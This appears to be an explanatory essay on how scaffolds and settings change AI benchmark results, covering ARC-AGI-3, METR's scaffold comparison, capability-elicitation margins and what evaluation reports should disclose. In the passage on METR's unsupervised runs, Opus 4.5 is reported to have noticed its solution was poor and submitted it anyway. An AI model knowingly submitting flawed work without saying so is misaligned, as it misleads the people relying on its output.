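Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score came with a provider adapter. The last two standard scores come from posts by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). The setup for Fable 5.2's 97.72% is inferred from its much lower standard score. For some other models, such as Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, the results page alone doesn't show which setup was used.

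TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* puts the like-for-like rise for OpenAI's models at 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of about 55 points. Someone who reads down the page would conclude that the models went from 7.8% to 99.9% in two months, and the article notes that this comparison spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage.

The setup may also affect which model ranks first. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 2.3 points on the results page but trails it by almost 9 in the standard setup. These are single runs, possibly at different levels of reasoning effort, so neither ranking is certain.

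### The case for each setup

ARC Prize argues for the standard setup partly because a shared interface allows a fair, direct comparison between providers. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

The original rules were meant to exclude scaffolds that do the reasoning for the model. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a hand-built scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% score evidently depended a lot on the work of the people who built the scaffold.

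OpenAI objects that the standard setup misrepresents how its models work. Its staff looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Past moves and some brief notes remained in its context, but the model had to interpret the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product Codex also preserve it.

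Switching on retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings on the score. The company had an obvious interest in a better result, but ARC Prize later found a larger effect in runs with Astra on games that aren't public.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different sets of games and different setups. In the standard setup, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but only 7.8% on the semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses for its official scores.

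ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He would still bar scaffolds made for the benchmark but allow general settings that every customer can use, if evaluators report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings. ARC Prize now plans to report both setups.

This seems the right outcome, because a uniform scaffold hurts some models more than others, depending on how their developers trained them. The Decoder also reports a question over whether the setup was uniform, since ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered.

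The standard setup is also not clearly the fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a scaffold where the model could write and run its own code, and Astra built maze solvers and programs that predicted how guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results separately because its human players had no code interpreter.

### METR's comparison of scaffolds

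The research organisation METR faced a similar objection from the other direction. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete with 50% probability. For GPT-5 this is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR has made most of its measurements in two general scaffolds of its own. One is a version of ReAct, the simple loop that Starace used as a baseline. The other, Triframe, divides the work into roles. Before each action, an advisor proposes a strategy, several actors suggest actions, and several raters compare them. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated action.

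Critics argued that results from ReAct and Triframe must understate what the models can do, since Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into Claude Code and Codex. METR tested this claim in a comparison reported in February 2026. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its earlier measurements of the same models in ReAct and Triframe, respectively.

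METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is close to chance. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favours Triframe but is not statistically significant. The token limit doesn't seem to have limited Claude Code's performance, since raising it from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate.

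This counters the claim that commercial scaffolds are obviously better on METR's tasks, but it doesn't show that the scaffolds perform equally well. The bootstrap percentages indicate which scaffold is more likely to be ahead, but not by how much. Critics also complain that METR has too few long tasks to measure strong models precisely, and METR itself warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also describes its adaptations of the two commercial products as rough, and it didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might do better in Codex.

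METR's agents also worked alone, whereas programmers usually check on Claude Code and Codex as they work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more for a user who wasn't there. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code noticed at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. A person watching might have caught that. So programmers could be right that these products help them a great deal, even if METR's measurements of autonomous work are sound.

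ARC Prize found a very large difference between setups and METR detected none, but they varied different things. METR compared scaffolds that were all in use for long tasks, whereas ARC Prize's standard setup withholds a kind of memory that OpenAI's models rely on. A simple scaffold may be adequate if it doesn't take away something the model needs.

METR can use different scaffolds for different models. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small set of development tasks, where they choose among scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex and fix any spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, so they don't choose a scaffold for its performance on the test.

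### Choosing a scaffold for the purpose

A common scaffold makes sense for comparing models, but one isn't enough, because on some leaderboards the ranking can change with the scaffold. Testing the models in several scaffolds, with the same tools and token limit in each, would show whether the ranking holds. Also running each model in its developer's recommended setup would show whether the common scaffolds handicap one of them. If that setup adds tools, though, the comparison has the same flaw as the meta-prompting test, where no baseline had Python.

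Tests for dangerous capabilities need the best scaffold that evaluators can find, because a low score may only reflect a poor setup. If ARC-AGI-3 had measured a dangerous skill, GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% would have looked reassuring, even though two settings available to any developer nearly tripled its score on the public games. A high score in any legitimate setup shows that a system has the capability.

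Chollet's ban on custom scaffolds makes sense for measuring general intelligence, but it would be a mistake in a test of whether a model could be misused. An attacker who wants one particular result can build a scaffold for it. TNW reports that a scaffold built by Nvidia took Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. Even an evaluator's best score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may find a better scaffold later. Decisions about whether a model is safe to release should leave a margin for that.

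For a buyer, a minimal-scaffold result or a record score is less useful than a test of the version that staff or customers will get, at its normal settings and price. A company that connects to GPT-5.6 without retained reasoning may see much weaker results than one that follows OpenAI's advice. If people will supervise the system in practice, they should also supervise it in the test.

### What a report has to state

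Most published evaluations leave out information readers need to make these distinctions. *Frontier Lag* audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, of which 4,766 were available in full text and 3,052 of those could be assessed for complete disclosure. Only 36 of the 3,052 (1.2%) stated every setting that applied to their main model. Papers usually described the prompting strategy (71.9%), but far fewer reported whether reasoning mode was on (21.2%) or whether the model had tools (5.6%), where those settings applied. Complete disclosure rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

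The exact rates are uncertain because a language model extracted these details, and the checks against human coders in the paper's tables cover other fields. When a paper omits these details, readers can't tell whether its result would apply to another configuration, though its conclusion may still be correct.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) looks at a much smaller sample and finds that cost is the worst-reported item. It uses the term "harness drift" when papers report scores on the same benchmark from different scaffolds without specifying which one they used. Another recurring problem is "silent subsetting", in which researchers run only some of the tasks but report the result as if they had run them all.

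*Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist and sets three items as the minimum for a paper to be considered: the exact model version, the kind of capability claim, and whether reasoning was on. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same model at the same reasoning effort, and only the checklist's separate item on scaffolding would distinguish them. That item should also be part of the minimum for any test in which a model takes more than one step.

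To make a score interpretable, a report needs to state:

- the exact model version, the date of the test, and the reasoning setting
- the scaffold and its version, with its prompts and any roles
- what the model can see of its earlier reasoning and actions, and what happens when the history gets too long
- the tools available, the limits on tokens and steps, and the actual cost
- which tasks the evaluators ran, how many times, and how they counted technical failures
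- how many configurations they tried, and whether they chose among them on separate tasks

If the publisher later changes a figure, it should say why. TNW reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 launch post after publication, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI has suggested making it the norm to explain such changes.

Much of this can go in an appendix, but the setup has to appear wherever the score does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says in its opening paragraph that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". It would be more informative to say that GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort and in one run per setup, scored 62.7% on the semi-private games when it couldn't see its earlier reasoning, and 98.6% with OpenAI's memory features.
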